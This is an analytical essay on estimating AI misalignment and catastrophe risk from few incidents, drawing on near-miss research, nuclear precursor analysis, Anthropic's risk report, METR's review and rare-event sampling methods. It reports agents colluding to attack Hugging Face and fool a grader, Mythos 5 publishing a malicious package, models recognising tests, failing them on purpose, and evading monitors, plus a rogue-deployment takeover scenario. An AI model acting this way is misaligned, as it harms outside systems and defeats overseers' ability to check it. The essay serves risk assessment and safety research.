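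Whether a near miss reassures people can depend on whether it did visible damage. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants who were told about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm were less likely to prepare for the next one than those who knew nothing about earlier storms or had heard about a near miss with obvious damage. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic but did not change their general appetite for risk.

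Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, examined when near misses make people complacent and when they prompt people to act. They call a near miss resilient if people see it as proof that the system coped, and vulnerable if people see it as a disaster that luck prevented. The same event can be either, depending on how someone describes it. AIHA, an American association for workplace health professionals, points out that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear nothing. So even a company that frankly describes its AI incidents as lucky escapes can't count on its staff becoming more careful.

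These risks were mostly imagined or simulated, and the people facing them had little at stake. Airlines have a great deal at stake, but they show a similar pattern. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) reports that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of commercial flights, and that very few of these errors lead to accidents. A study by Peter Madsen with Dillon and Tinsley found that US airlines learned well from accidents but ignored too many near misses.

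### Learning from a single event

A company with four incidents can't wait until it has enough to fit a curve like the one for the O-rings. March and colleagues describe two ways organisations learn from so few cases. One is to experience an event more richly, by studying the decisions and reactions along the way and asking several observers to interpret it, instead of recording only how it ended. The other is to simulate experience by working out what might have happened if small details had been different.

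Anthropic read its transcripts closely and reran them with edited evidence. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends the same approach to airlines, which now have so few accidents that they would learn almost nothing from accidents alone. It suggests treating a unique event as a detailed story instead of a single data point.

A detailed account can still be wrong. March and colleagues distinguish between an organisation's need to agree on what happened and its need to be right about it, and warn that their methods guarantee neither. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack was clear and coherent, but it left out the cooperation between agents.

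### Precursor analysis

Nuclear regulators quantify what might have happened in an incident. In 1978, an expert committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study precursors, events that could have led to severe damage if more had gone wrong. The commission began these studies in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. If something disturbed the plant, such as the loss of outside electricity, analysts run a computer model of the plant that assumes the event happened. They mark any equipment that failed as unavailable and let everything else fail with its usual probability. The model gives the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given the event. If a component was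 broken for a while but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the broken component raised the chance of core damage over that period.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally classes an event as a precursor if its estimated risk of core damage is at least one in a million. If the risk is at least one in 1,000, the event is a significant precursor, and the commission reports it to Congress. A relief valve that failed to open at a Texas plant in 2024 added about three in a million to the risk, according to the commission's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025). At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, inspectors found in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. No accident followed, but the commission rated the plant's condition as a significant precursor.

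We can sketch the same calculation for Mythos 5's malicious package, using invented probabilities. Given that the model published the package and fifteen outside systems installed it, we ask what else would have had to go wrong.

| Further step towards severe damage | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one of the fifteen systems controls something critical | 14% |
| The model uses its access in a way that could cause severe damage | 20% |
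| Nobody stops it in time | 30% |
| All three | 0.8% |

The 14 per cent figure is based on each system having a 1 per cent chance of being critical (1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14). A hundred incidents like this would have about a 57 per cent chance of including at least one severe accident, although almost all of them would look mild individually.

Motive also affects the calculation. If the model hid its actions so well that people failed to stop it 90 per cent of the time, the total would rise from 0.8 to 2.5 per cent. Judging the incidents benign can therefore lower the estimated danger, but not to zero.

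Nuclear analysts start with a detailed model of each plant and long records of how often pumps and generators fail. AI companies have nothing comparable. Reruns could help with the second step by measuring how often a model uses stolen access destructively, but the first step requires information about strangers' computers. Multiplying the steps' probabilities together could also mislead if one cause affects several steps, and the method leaves out any path to disaster that nobody has imagined.

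### Do minor accidents predict major ones?

Without a model of each incident, a company might count minor incidents and assume that serious ones rise and fall with them. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, popularized this idea in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He claimed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

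The safety engineer Fred Manuele has criticised the ratio because nobody can check it against Heinrich's original records, which are lost. Heinrich also described groups of similar accidents, whereas later users applied the ratio to everything that happened at a workplace. The ratio is plausible when the same event can have a mild or severe result. People who slip on an icy step usually get a bruise and occasionally break a hip, so clearing the ice prevents both. But clearing icy steps at an oil refinery does not prevent explosions, which have different causes.

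An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The independent panel that later examined BP's American refineries found that the company had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

Nuclear precursors don't follow a useful ratio either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried nearly 70 times the risk of each of the others, so the number of precursors would have been a poor measure of the danger.

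Small reckless incidents with AI may well predict larger ones, because a model that ignores one permission problem may ignore another with more at stake. They predict deliberate sabotage less well if sabotage has a different cause. In that case, a company could nearly eliminate its benign incidents without reducing the rate of malign ones.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a warning?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the attack, argued in a personal essay that it was a major warning and might be the last one this clear. Like a precursor analysis, Cotra's argument concerns how much more would have had to go wrong. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or read a hidden answer file. This time, hundreds of agents organised an attack together, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

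Cotra felt that this was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover. Another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to maintain a rogue deployment, a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Cotra thought agents would probably be able to set one up within six months. The agents could then weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models, and gradually gain control as staff handed over more of their work.

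The opposite view is that visible, narrow failures are what we should expect from a system that people can correct. The agents were only trying to pass a test, and they left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct their actions. OpenAI could then fix the weaknesses. A developer who never saw such failures would have fewer chances to learn.

Cotra's "more than half the way" is a judgment made without an agreed scale, and two data points are a weak basis for predicting the next jump. The remaining steps are also large. Hiding from a company for months is much harder than fooling a grader for a few days, and the company would have to miss or ignore the signs the whole time.

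Cotra has the better argument about barriers and luck, though. The agents made little effort to deceive people because they were focused on the grader. Nothing in the test would have stopped them from trying to deceive people if they had cared about human investigators instead, so luck was a large part of why they left a clear trail of evidence.

Whether the system can be corrected depends on what people do after they see a failure. OpenAI discovered the message board, but that did not prevent the attack. In the simulated exercises, by contrast, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code far less often than Mythos 5. Successful correction would look like this, although the comparison alone doesn't show what caused the improvement.

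## Does a good record carry over to new models and higher stakes?

If Mythos 5.1 behaves better than Mythos 5, the older model's record is a poor guide to the newer one because it overstates the risk. Any forecast from a record assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. Statisticians call trials exchangeable if a given set of outcomes is equally probable in any order. If we learn that one of eleven models is dangerous, for example, the models are exchangeable when we have no more reason to suspect the newest than any other.

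A good record may not carry over when a developer trains a new model, or gives an old one different work with more access and more at stake. It also may not carry over if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

More data of the same kind can't remove the doubt about whether the future will resemble the past. Suppose we estimate from a record that the risk is 1 per cent if the future does resemble the past, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it doesn't, in which case the risk is 20 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9 per cent. A longer clean record could bring the 1 per cent down towards zero, but the overall risk would never fall below 2 per cent.

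### The argument from earlier models

Anthropic makes a forecast of this kind in its August *Risk Report*, which covers the models it had on 15 July 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and Model 2, which is for internal use. The company argues that these models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Misalignment is severe if it could contribute to a catastrophe by one of eight listed routes, such as sabotaging safety research, and pervasive if it affects so many kinds of input that it should show up in training or testing.

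Anthropic bases its case partly on having seen no such misalignment in its earlier, less capable models. It thinks it would have noticed, because its models are unlikely to be good at working secretly against their overseers. It trained the new models in similar ways, so it expects them to be similar in this respect. Anthropic's February report already included experience with earlier models as part of its case.

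Suppose Anthropic had found no severe misalignment in ten earlier models, would certainly have caught it in any of them, and could treat the next model as exchangeable with them. The formula for a clean record then gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 26 per cent on the share of such models that are severely misaligned. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next model is severely misaligned at one in 12, or about 8 per cent. Running each of the ten models a billion more times would tell us more about those models but would not increase the number of models in the sample. Anyone who puts the risk much below 8 per cent is relying mostly on other evidence.

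As with incidents, if Anthropic's checks would catch only half of severely misaligned models, the upper bound doubles, here to 52 per cent. If they would catch only a quarter, ten severely misaligned models would all pass about 6 per cent of the time, so there would be no upper bound.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice pervasive misalignment. He points out that the company overlooked its own models' attacks on real organisations until events at OpenAI prompted a review. But pervasive misalignment should be easier to find than seven bad runs. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 runs and monitors caught only 1 per cent of those cases, 10 million runs would still produce about ten detections. The chance of no detections would be about one in 22,000, unless the monitors missed every case for the same reason.

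### How similar is the next model?

Similar training can make ten clean models more informative than the 26 per cent bound implies. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Anthropic's training makes every model severely misaligned, and a 90 per cent chance that it makes none of them so. If its checks have an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each misaligned model, ten clean models reduce the 10 per cent chance to about 0.01 per cent. The next model would almost certainly be safe, because in this example either all the models are misaligned or none are.

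However, the company also checks its models in similar ways. If there is a one-in-five chance that the checks can't detect this kind of misalignment in any model, the 10 per cent falls only to about 2 per cent, and further models with clean records barely reduce it.

Whether the next model is similar can depend on what we measure. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of capabilities, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A safety argument that depends on models being bad at research would carry over less well than we would expect from the general index.

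Anthropic trained the early version of Opus 4.6 on a significantly different mix of environments from its later models, and gave this as one reason for investigating that model's incident in less depth. A record that includes both therefore combines results from models trained in different ways.

Mythos 5 is a small test of forecasting from earlier models. It was an outlier, with especially poor results on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. A forecaster in early 2026 might have expected further improvement, because biased reasoning had generally declined across Anthropic's earlier released models. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. This doesn't refute the argument from earlier models, which concerns a more dangerous kind of misalignment, but it shows that a good trend can end with the next model and that standard checks can miss the change.

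Developers can reduce this problem by stating in advance which later models an assessment covers. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and set conditions under which its conclusions would apply to another model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. The company also left out most of the evidence it had gathered since releasing Opus 4, so that the analysis could apply to other models. Such conditions weaken an assessment's claim about the future, but they let readers tell when it no longer applies.

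### Anthropic's other evidence

Anthropic gives three reasons, besides its record with earlier models, to doubt that its new models are pervasively misaligned. First, when it deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, their misbehaviour wasn't subtle, which suggests that it would also notice pervasive misalignment that arose by accident. The attack on Hugging Face made the company less confident that it would. Second, it thinks the new models' training was somewhat unlikely to produce pervasive misalignment without any sign during training. Third, it assessed the new models directly, which gave many opportunities for signs of misalignment to appear.

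If these four reasons are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a sound model, together they reach 3⁴, or 81. But the evidence from earlier models, from deliberately misaligned models and from the direct assessment all depends on misbehaviour being visible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a misaligned model is good enough at hiding to make all three worthless. The combined ratio falls to 22.5:

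1 / (0.9 × (1/3)⁴ + 0.1 × 1/3) = 22.5

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models were good at acting covertly. Its evidence that they are not comes from tests in which models did poorly at tasks such as disguising their actions and working through problems without writing out their reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion is probably true for now, but objects that a model with these abilities might also recognise the tests and hide what it can do.

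Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under narrow conditions that training and testing can miss. It thinks this could cause only limited harm, because a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and current models are not capable enough. It also expects a harmful plan to involve repeated attempts, some of which monitors would see. If a plan took 100 suspicious actions and monitors had a 5 per cent chance of catching each one, the plan would escape notice 0.6 per cent of the time. The calculation fails if one excuse gets every action past the monitor, as Mythos 5's claims about a simulation probably would have.

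Mowshowitz doubts that the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is as reassuring as Anthropic suggests. A model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has enough power to gain a great deal by acting. The earlier models' good behaviour would be poor evidence about either case. The second case broadens the concern about a model that waits until it is unobserved, since a model could wait for higher stakes instead.

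Mowshowitz also questions whether dealing with eight routes to catastrophe is much evidence that Anthropic can deal with others. The eight would be a fair test of Anthropic's safeguards only if the company had not designed them with those routes in mind. Even if the eight were a random sample of all possible routes, eight successes would only put an upper bound of 31 per cent on the share of routes the safeguards don't cover.

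Anthropic makes some allowance for these doubts. Its individual claims would imply that the risk from misalignment is very low, but it rated the risk as low because it was uncertain about the analysis.

### METR's review

METR's researchers reached the same rating for a different reason. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

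Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed that risk was low, but they did not investigate the models separately. Their criticism carries more weight because they had seen more of the company's own case than the public had.

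A low risk that depends on limited capability may not last:

chance of disaster = chance that a model tries to cause one × chance that it succeeds

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would try to cause a disaster, and that an attempt would succeed one time in 1,000. The chance of disaster is then one in 10,000. If a later model is just as likely to try but would succeed half the time, the chance rises to 5 per cent, which is 500 times higher. A record of no disasters among weak models would be almost as likely if the models' motives were bad as if they were good.

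Capability was already a concern in another part of the *Risk Report*, on AI systems that automate research and development. METR had much more access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and it again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve AI research might suddenly produce far more capable successors. If that happens, an earlier finding of low risk may no longer hold.

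### From ten attempts to a campaign

If limited capability is the main reason for confidence, testers need to show that a model can't complete a dangerous task, however often it tries. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies one common way to test this. Testers divide the task, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, into milestones that the agent must pass in order. They start the agent from a prepared position before each milestone and give it a few tries. If it fails every time, the result is called a clean sheet.

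In one example, an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. How many attempts at individual milestones could it make in actual use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1 per cent?

If the agent passed each milestone 8.8 per cent of the time, it would fail all 40 tests about 2.5 per cent of the time:

(1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025

At 97.5 per cent confidence, the clean record therefore can't rule out a success rate of 8.8 per cent at every milestone. The rates could differ between milestones, but equal rates give the agent the best chance of finishing.

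If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The chance that four given attempts all succeed is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006 per cent. A run of four can start at any of the first 166 of the 169 attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most 166 × 0.006 per cent, or about 1 per cent.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, in any order. The chance of at least four successes is about 0.8 per cent in ten attempts and 1.2 per cent in 11, so the same clean record is enough to certify only ten attempts, down from 169.

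| What a failure erases | Attempts certified at 1% risk | Chance of finishing in 100 attempts, at 8.8% per milestone |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 169 | under 0.6% |
| Progress since the halfway point | 20 | 16% |
| Nothing | 10 | 98% |

The middle row applies the same counting method to an agent that saves its progress once, after two milestones. The last column shows what the clean record can't rule out. It isn't a prediction of what the agent will do, since the agent's true success rates could be far below 8.8 per cent.

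Testers would need about 190 failures at each milestone, instead of ten, to certify 169 attempts for an agent that keeps all its progress. The gap grows with longer campaigns. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that sixteen times as many attempts require about sixteen times as many clean tests if failures erase no progress, but only about twice as many if every failure erases all of it.

Agents doing real work often keep their progress. They can save files, write notes for later runs and reuse passwords they have found. Giving an agent a longer job and a permanent memory may therefore greatly increase its chance of completing a dangerous task, even if it becomes no better at any single step.

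### Does the test apply to real use?

Even the figure of ten attempts depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. It requires that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than it was from the prepared position in the test. The tests can't show whether this holds. It would fail if the agent learned from its mistakes, got help from a user or reached a milestone with useful information that the testers had not supplied. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't take a shortcut that skips a milestone.

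The assumption has to hold in every situation the agent might reach, not just on average. Suppose a task has two milestones, and both are trivial on one network in ten and impossible on the other nine. An agent that tries either milestone on a random network succeeds 10 per cent of the time. It also passes both in two attempts 10 per cent of the time, because both milestones are trivial on the same networks. If the successes were independent, it would pass both only 1 per cent of the time.

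A similar problem arises if the agent fails tests on purpose. A clean record would then reflect how well it chose to perform in front of testers, and might be no evidence of what it could do elsewhere.

Real use can also be safer than a test. Anthropic tried its released models' safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. It found that Claude Fable 5's cyberattack filters would have blocked all three, and that the filters that check actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. Newer monitors that can stop a model while it is running also caught these behaviours reliably. A rate measured without these protections therefore probably overstates the risk of similar attacks in ordinary use, although Anthropic already knew about the incidents it used for these tests.

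### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief that it is being tested. People usually worry that it makes a model look safer than it is, because the model may behave well just to pass the test. But it can also make a model look less safe than it is, if the model acts recklessly because it believes nobody can get hurt.

Anthropic's simulated version of the package incident shows how hard it is to tell these effects apart. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did harm less often than Mythos 5, and only after correctly stating that something in their surroundings was simulated. But Mythos 5 also made that claim on the real internet, where its reasoning treated 72 per cent of the results of its actions as part of a simulation. The newer models might therefore not leave real systems alone.

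What matters in real use is how often a model mistakes a real system for a fake one:

harm on real systems = chance of mistaking them for fake × chance of harm after that mistake

Suppose a model does harm in 30 per cent of cases when it believes a system is fake, and never otherwise. It will do harm in 0.3 per cent of cases involving real systems if it mistakes one real system in 100 for a fake, and in 24 per cent if it mistakes eight in ten. A simulation can measure the 30 per cent, but testers need evidence from real or very realistic systems to measure how often the model makes the mistake.

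### Better training or better guesses?

Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5 in studies of the AISI incident. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

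A lower failure rate in tests can't settle this by itself. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 80 per cent of tests and a new one in 32 per cent. The new model might misbehave 32 per cent of the time everywhere, including in real use. Or it might be just as bad as the old one but recognise 60 per cent of tests and behave perfectly in those, which also gives 0.4 × 80%, or 32 per cent. In the second case, it would still misbehave 80 per cent of the time in real use, two and a half times as often as in the first.

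In its September assessment, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on that test. This supports the idea that better training could have caused part of the improvement. It doesn't rule out test awareness, because a model can recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test.

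Anthropic acknowledges that models don't always write down their suspicions, so counting only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test doesn't exclude every run in which it suspected one. Testers can also vary how realistic a scenario looks and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If misbehaviour rises as the scenario becomes more convincing, the model was probably behaving well because it suspected a test. If misbehaviour stays the same, suspicion is a less likely explanation for the good behaviour, provided the changes altered what the model believed.

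Developers may also train models to do well on particular tests, whether or not the models recognise them. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether good results on companies' alignment tests reflect anything more than such training. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models are overfitted to its assessment in this way. But it has now added tests based on its incidents, and Mowshowitz points out that developers who know what they will measure are likely to optimise for it, sometimes subtly.

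Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments, but it lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than it believes. Mowshowitz replies that awareness is most damaging in the cases that matter, because a dangerously misaligned model has the most reason to look for signs of a test.

Suppose an assessment passes every sound model and catches 80 per cent of the misaligned models that don't recognise it as a test, but none of those that do. If 30 per cent of misaligned models recognise it, 44 per cent of them will pass, so a sound model is about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. If 90 per cent recognise it, 92 per cent will pass and the ratio falls to 1.09, which makes a pass almost no evidence that a model is sound. A developer that measured recognition only in well-behaved models could easily use the 30 per cent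 figure when the true one was 90.

Monitored trials inside the company avoid part of this problem because the work is real, so a model sees fewer signs of a test. Mowshowitz considers these trials valuable. But a model may still behave well because it expects its overseers to read the logs. If so, its good record would carry over only to places where it also expects the logs to be read.

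## Can behaviour too rare to observe be estimated another way?

Testers can't measure how often a failure happens by counting if it never happens in their tests. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 attempts. Testers who try it 500 times will see no harmful answer about 95 per cent of the time. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.6 per cent, which is 60 times the true rate. Red-teamers, who search for inputs that make a model fail, may find a failure sooner, but finding one doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

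Failures this rare are easy to overlook. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them and Qwen to 64 per cent.

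### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues estimate these rates with importance sampling, a long-established statistical method. Testers sample from a distribution in which failures are common, then give each failure less weight to correct for this. Here, they sample from an altered version of the model that is more willing to cause harm.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully 0.01 per cent of the time and the altered version does so 20 per cent of the time. A harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the altered version, so each one counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. If 500 answers from the altered version include 100 harmful ones, the estimated rate for the original model is

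(100 × 1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. The typical error from chance is about 9 per cent of the true rate. Testers who sampled from the original model would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

In practice, each harmful answer has its own weight. If the original model gives answer x with probability p(x) and the altered version gives it with probability q(x), the weight is p(x)/q(x). The estimate from k answers is

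(1/k) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers)

Testers can calculate both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it might write next.

To alter a model, Angell and colleagues average its internal activity over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then add the difference between the two averages to its activity as it writes. If they add too much, the altered version mostly gives answers that the original would hardly ever give, and the estimates become erratic. They therefore tune the amount automatically, and can blend the two versions or switch back to the original partway through an answer.

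They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. The two generally agreed, although the estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answers, so the comparison doesn't test the method on the rarest failures, where testers need it most.

The method depends on the altered version failing in the same ways as the original. Suppose half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the altered version gives only once in 100,000 attempts. In 500 attempts, testers will miss that kind 99.5 per cent of the time and report about half the true rate. If one such answer turns up, its large weight will push the estimate to about 1 per cent, roughly 100 times too high. Over many repeated tests, the estimates would average out to the true rate because these rare overestimates offset the much more common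 underestimates.

This problem could be severe for AI agents, because the weight for a whole run is the product of the weights for its steps. Mythos 5 published its malicious package at around action 1,400. If the altered version's probability for each action differed from the original's by 1 per cent, always in the same direction, the weight for a run of that length would differ from 1 by a factor of about a million. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to longer conversations, but they tested it only on single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning. They also used AI judges to decide which answers were harmful, so any mistakes by the judges carry over to the estimates.

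An accurate estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 19 per cent when it was asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs most "potently".

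### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling works well only if testers can make failures common. Multilevel splitting instead requires a score that shows how close each run came to failing. Testers set a series of thresholds, L₁, L₂ and so on, up to the score that counts as failure, and write the chance of failure as a product:

P(failure) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂ after L₁) × … × P(fail after the last threshold)

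A one-in-a-million failure might consist of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Testers could start with 1,000 runs and keep the 100 that came closest to failure. They would copy these until they had 1,000 again, then vary the copies at random without letting any end up further from failure than the least close of the 100. Six rounds would take about 6,000 runs, and under ideal conditions the testers' estimate would typically be off by about 23 per cent. With 6,000 ordinary runs, they would have a 99.4 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

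The milestone tests described earlier also divide a task into steps, but the agent has to complete them in order. In multilevel splitting, the thresholds are only points on a score, and testers can choose these points as they go.

The method works only if the score rises before a failure happens. It would work well for a run that gets steadily closer to a forbidden system. But if a model behaved perfectly until it saw a certain password and then attacked, the runs closest to failure would look like the rest, and testers would probably discard them. The copies also have to become varied enough to represent all the ways of reaching a threshold, or the later rounds will explore only a few lucky runs.

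### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Developers also want to know what will happen when a model receives many more queries than they can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. They first measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a specified harmful output. Even if no test query produces that output, some are more likely to do so than others.

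The riskiest query in a large set is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small set. Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a power law. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−s)

where C and s are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In the invented example below, s is about 0.3, so the left-hand side halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

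| Number of queries (n) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest, Q(n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 8 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | Forecast |
| 1 million | about 1 in 3 | 0.5 | Forecast |

Testers who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful output. Yet according to the forecast, a million queries would probably include one that produces harmful output about a third of the time.

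Extreme value theory gives a mathematical reason to expect a pattern like this. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies to a transformed version of the elicitation probabilities.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low.

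Across all test sizes, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking and other misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. Their average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers would most need a forecast when no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with an error of 14 points compared with 18 for the simpler method.

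Anthropic's research summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, describes using a test of a few thousand queries to forecast the worst risk among millions. Jones and colleagues think the method could be extended this far, but they compared its forecasts only with query sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, and they always drew both sets from the same source. Real users may ask different questions from those in the test, and attackers can change their approach once they see what fails.

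The forecast also depends on the riskiest queries in the test following the same smooth pattern as the riskier ones still to come. Suppose one query in a million contains a signal that makes a model misbehave every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the signal. If it does, its ten riskiest queries would provide no evidence that the signal exists.

### Estimating risk from a model's internals

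All these methods fail if a model misbehaves only under conditions that testers can't find or approach. The Alignment Research Center's 2024 proposal, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, suggests estimating the chance of a catastrophic action without finding an input that causes one. Researchers would instead search the model's internal workings for conditions that would lead to such an action.

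In the proposal's example, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all strongly active at once. If each is strongly active on one input in 100, and the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are is (1/100)²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰, which is too low to measure by sampling. But this calculation is valid only if the features are independent. If the same inputs activated all 20, the true chance would be one in 100.

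The Alignment Research Center hopes that even rough estimates could expose a model that only pretends to be safe. Even if such a model is very good at recognising tests, it will probably miss one occasionally. A benign model would be much less likely to take a complicated catastrophic action by accident. Suppose the deceptive model would act catastrophically in one test in a trillion and the benign one in fewer than one in 10³⁰. Ordinary testing would very likely find nothing in either, but an estimate of these probabilities could be wrong by a factor of a million and still distinguish the two models.

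Researchers would produce such estimates by tracking the range of possible internal activity from one layer of the network to the next. They would also need a catastrophe detector, a program that flags catastrophic actions but almost never flags useful ones. The Alignment Research Center doesn't know how to build one. Its approach also hadn't beaten importance sampling in its experiments at the time.

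Those experiments used a much simpler problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random strings of tokens, such as fragments of Python code, to small models with one, two or four layers. They asked how often a model would predict a particular next token. The true rates, which they measured with about 4.3 billion runs, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

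Their main method for using internal activity splits the activity from each run into two parts, then pairs each first part with every second part from the other runs, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,000 runs into more than 4 billion imaginary ones. The method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that use a model's internals because importance sampling has to find inputs that make the model fail. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but a researcher can estimate how often the code will appear by treating the output as random.

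### Splitting in the space of internal activity

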